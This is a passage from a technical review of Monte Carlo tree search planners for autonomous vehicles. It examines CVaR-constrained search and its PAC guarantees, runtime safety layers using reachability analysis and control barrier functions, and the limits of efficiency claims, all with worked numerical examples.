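The tree searches, from the 2016 merging planner to the 2026 ramp method, controlled only simulated vehicles. The single-car planner in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Behavior Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2023) had not yet been tested on a real vehicle either. The paper assumes perfect sensing and prediction, and calls real-world scenarios "the ultimate test".

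### A limit on the worst outcomes

Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, build a constraint into the search itself. They measure danger by conditional value at risk (CVaR), which Stegmaier and colleagues use to choose the final action. For a total cost C and a level α, it is

CVaR_α(C) = E[ C | C ≥ VaR_α(C) ]

VaR_α(C) is the cost that a share α of outcomes does not exceed. With α = 0.9, CVaR is the average cost of the worst 10% of outcomes. Their first method, CVaR-MCTS, maximizes the reward while keeping this average below a budget τ. It selects the action with the highest value of

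Q + β_R·b − μ·( CVaR + β_C·b − B ), with b = √( ln N / (1 + n) )

Here Q is the average reward, N is the number of visits to the node, and n is the number of rollouts through the action. CVaR is the estimate from those rollouts, B is the remaining budget, and β_R and β_C are constants. The multiplier μ is again a weight on risk, but here it is adjustable, rising whenever the estimated CVaR exceeds the budget and falling otherwise.

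The guarantee is of the kind called probably approximately correct (PAC). "Probably" means with probability at least 1 − δ, and "approximately" means within a margin ε. If the estimated CVaR is within the budget, the true CVaR is at most τ + ε, provided that each node in the tree has at least this many visits:

N ≥ 4 · ln(2K/δ) / ( (1 − α)² · ε² )

K is the number of separate kinds of cost. With K = 1, costs between 0 and 1, α = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, each node needs about 148,000 visits to reach a margin of ε = 0.1. With 200 visits the margin is 2.7, which is larger than the maximum cost of 1, so the guarantee excludes no possible cost.

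The selection rule can work against this requirement. The two bonuses combine to (β_R − μ·β_C)·b, which is negative when μ exceeds β_R/β_C. The rule then penalizes actions with few visits, whose risk is least certain.

The proof has weaknesses too. It applies a standard inequality for independent samples to results from a tree search, where later samples depend on earlier ones. Shah and colleagues found a similar flaw in the 2006 proof. This proof also sets the number of samples equal to the number of steps in the planning horizon, which are different quantities.

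A second method, W-MCTS, protects against errors in the estimated distribution of costs. It considers every distribution within a certain distance of the estimate and uses an upper limit on their CVaR. In practice, this adds a safety margin of

ε₀ / ( (1 − α) · √N )

to the estimated CVaR. The theorem promises that the true CVaR is within the budget with probability at least 1 − 2/T² − 2·exp(−2ε₀²), where T is the number of rollouts. For about 95%, ε₀ has to be roughly 1.36. With α = 0.9 and 200 visits, the margin is then 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, so hardly any action could pass. The proof also needs a second margin for sampling error, about 0.23 at 200 rollouts, which is missing from the theorem's condition.

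In the traffic tests, one controlled car drives among vehicles that follow the IDM in four simulated scenes. A crash has the maximum cost of 1 per step, and driving off the lane costs less. These are the average CVaR values at α = 0.9 over 30 runs:

| Scene | Plain MCTS | CVaR-MCTS | W-MCTS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highway | 0.695 | 0.298 | 0.236 |
| Roundabout | 0.710 | 0.306 | 0.240 |
| Intersection | 0.724 | 0.332 | 0.270 |
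| Racetrack | 0.702 | 0.305 | 0.240 |

Both methods clearly reduce the worst costs, and they earn about twice the reward of plain MCTS. It is less clear whether they stay within the budget, which is 0.2 per step over 20 steps, or 4 in total. If the table gives total costs, even plain MCTS is far below the budget, so the tests don't show whether the constraint works. If it gives averages per step, every method exceeds 0.2. Zhang and colleagues do not report collision rates for these scenes.

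A limit on CVaR is also weaker than a ban on collisions. If a crash counts as a loss of 1 and every other outcome as 0, then with a 2% crash risk, crashes make up a fifth of the worst 10% of outcomes, and the CVaR is 0.2. A limit of 0.2 would permit the same 2% risk as the penalty of 50 in the earlier example.

The theorems and tests do not cover groups of vehicles. Giving each of four CAVs its own cost would raise the required visits per node by only 38%, because K appears inside a logarithm. But a joint search has many more nodes. Two CAVs have 81 joint actions, and visiting each joint action 148,000 times would take about 12 million rollouts for the first step alone.

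### A separate safety layer

A guarantee can also come from a simpler program that checks each action the tree search proposes before the vehicle carries it out. This program only has to recognize and replace dangerous actions, so engineers can analyse it without analysing the search. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent MCTS for Safety-Critical Coordination in Mixed-Autonomy Roundabouts* mentions reachability analysis and control barrier functions as ways to provide such formal guarantees, but uses risk-based pruning instead.

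Reachability analysis calculates every position that another vehicle could occupy, given limits on how it can move. If an HDV travelling at 10 m/s can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate at 3.5 m/s², its possible positions span 5.75 metres after one second and almost 21 metres after two. The layer approves an action only if the CAV stays clear of all these positions.

The layer cannot do this for a whole journey, because the possible positions would soon fill the road. It therefore pairs each short action with a fallback manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop in the lane, and approves the pair only if both are safe. If the next proposal fails the check, the vehicle carries out the fallback already verified. A vehicle that starts with a safe fallback thus always has one, as long as the assumptions hold. This would also solve a problem in the roundabout planner, which has no specified response when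 the search has pruned every action.

A control barrier function h is positive when the vehicle is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The layer permits only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −k·h

so h may fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero. For a car following another, h could be the gap s minus a minimum distance s₀ and a distance T·v that grows with the car's own speed v. If the car ahead drives at a constant speed v_f, the rule limits acceleration to

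a ≤ ( v_f − v + k·h ) / T

With s₀ = 2 metres, T = 1.5 seconds and k = 1 per second, a CAV travelling at 15 m/s behind a car at 12 m/s may accelerate at up to 1.7 m/s² when the gap is 30 metres. At 25 metres, it has to brake at 1.7 m/s² or more, whatever the search proposes. The rule takes little computation, but if the car ahead suddenly stopped at that distance, the CAV would have to brake at 9.7 m/s², which it may not be able to do. A valid barrier function has to include both vehicles' braking limits.

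Every such guarantee depends on assumptions about human drivers: a maximum acceleration, a longest reaction time and usually some respect for traffic rules. Without these assumptions, every action would be unsafe, because a driver could deliberately ram the CAV from behind. The guarantee also requires a maximum sensor error, and the layer enlarges the other vehicles' possible positions by that amount. Normally distributed errors have no maximum, so with them the guarantee holds only with a certain probability.

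Cautious assumptions reduce efficiency. For example, a CAV merges in front of an HDV while both travel at 20 m/s. The human driver reacts after one second, and the CAV may have to brake at 8 m/s². The CAV needs 20 metres behind it if the driver can also brake at 8 m/s², but 45 metres if the driver can brake at only 4 m/s². With 4 metres in front of the CAV and two 5-metre car lengths added, the required headway is 1.7 seconds in the first case and 2.95 seconds in the second. If 1,100 vehicles per hour arrive at random, the share of gaps long enough for the merge falls from 59% to 41%.

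The layer rules out some cooperative manoeuvres because it cannot assume that a driver will cooperate. It would reject a merge that is safe only if the driver behind makes room, even if most drivers do. The search can still have the vehicle signal or move closer, then complete the manoeuvre once the gap is long enough.

If the safety layer checks only the final action, the search may keep selecting a merge that the layer rejects while the vehicle uses up its lane. Applying the same rules whenever the search adds a node avoids this, but leaves time for fewer rollouts. With several CAVs, each fallback must also remain safe if another CAV switches to its own fallback or the radio fails.

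### What counts as efficient

Claims about efficiency are similarly limited, because a converged search returns the best plan only for its reward, horizon and traffic model. Changing any of these can change the plan. In Lenz and colleagues' merging test, the cooperation factor alone determined whether the car in the left lane held its speed, sped up or braked.

The best plan for the modelled vehicles can be bad for traffic as a whole. If a CAV slows down to save a merging car four seconds, and ten cars behind it lose half a second each, traffic as a whole loses one second. A planner that leaves those ten cars out of its reward would record a gain of almost four seconds. A short horizon has a similar effect because it leaves out later gains and losses.

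If every action's estimated value is within e of its true value, the action with the highest estimate is at most 2e worse than the best one. For example, if two actions both have an estimate of 10 and the errors are at most 1, their true values could be 9 and 11, so the planner could lose 2 points by choosing the first. Applying this bound requires a limit on e, and errors in the driver model, the leaf values and the sampling all contribute to e.

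Without such a limit, a planner can prove its plan is best only by ruling out the alternatives. Xu and colleagues did this for one case at an intersection, and Knies and Diermeyer used A* to do the same with up to four vehicles. MCTS is useful mainly where such checks take too long, so its users usually cannot measure how far a plan is from the best one.
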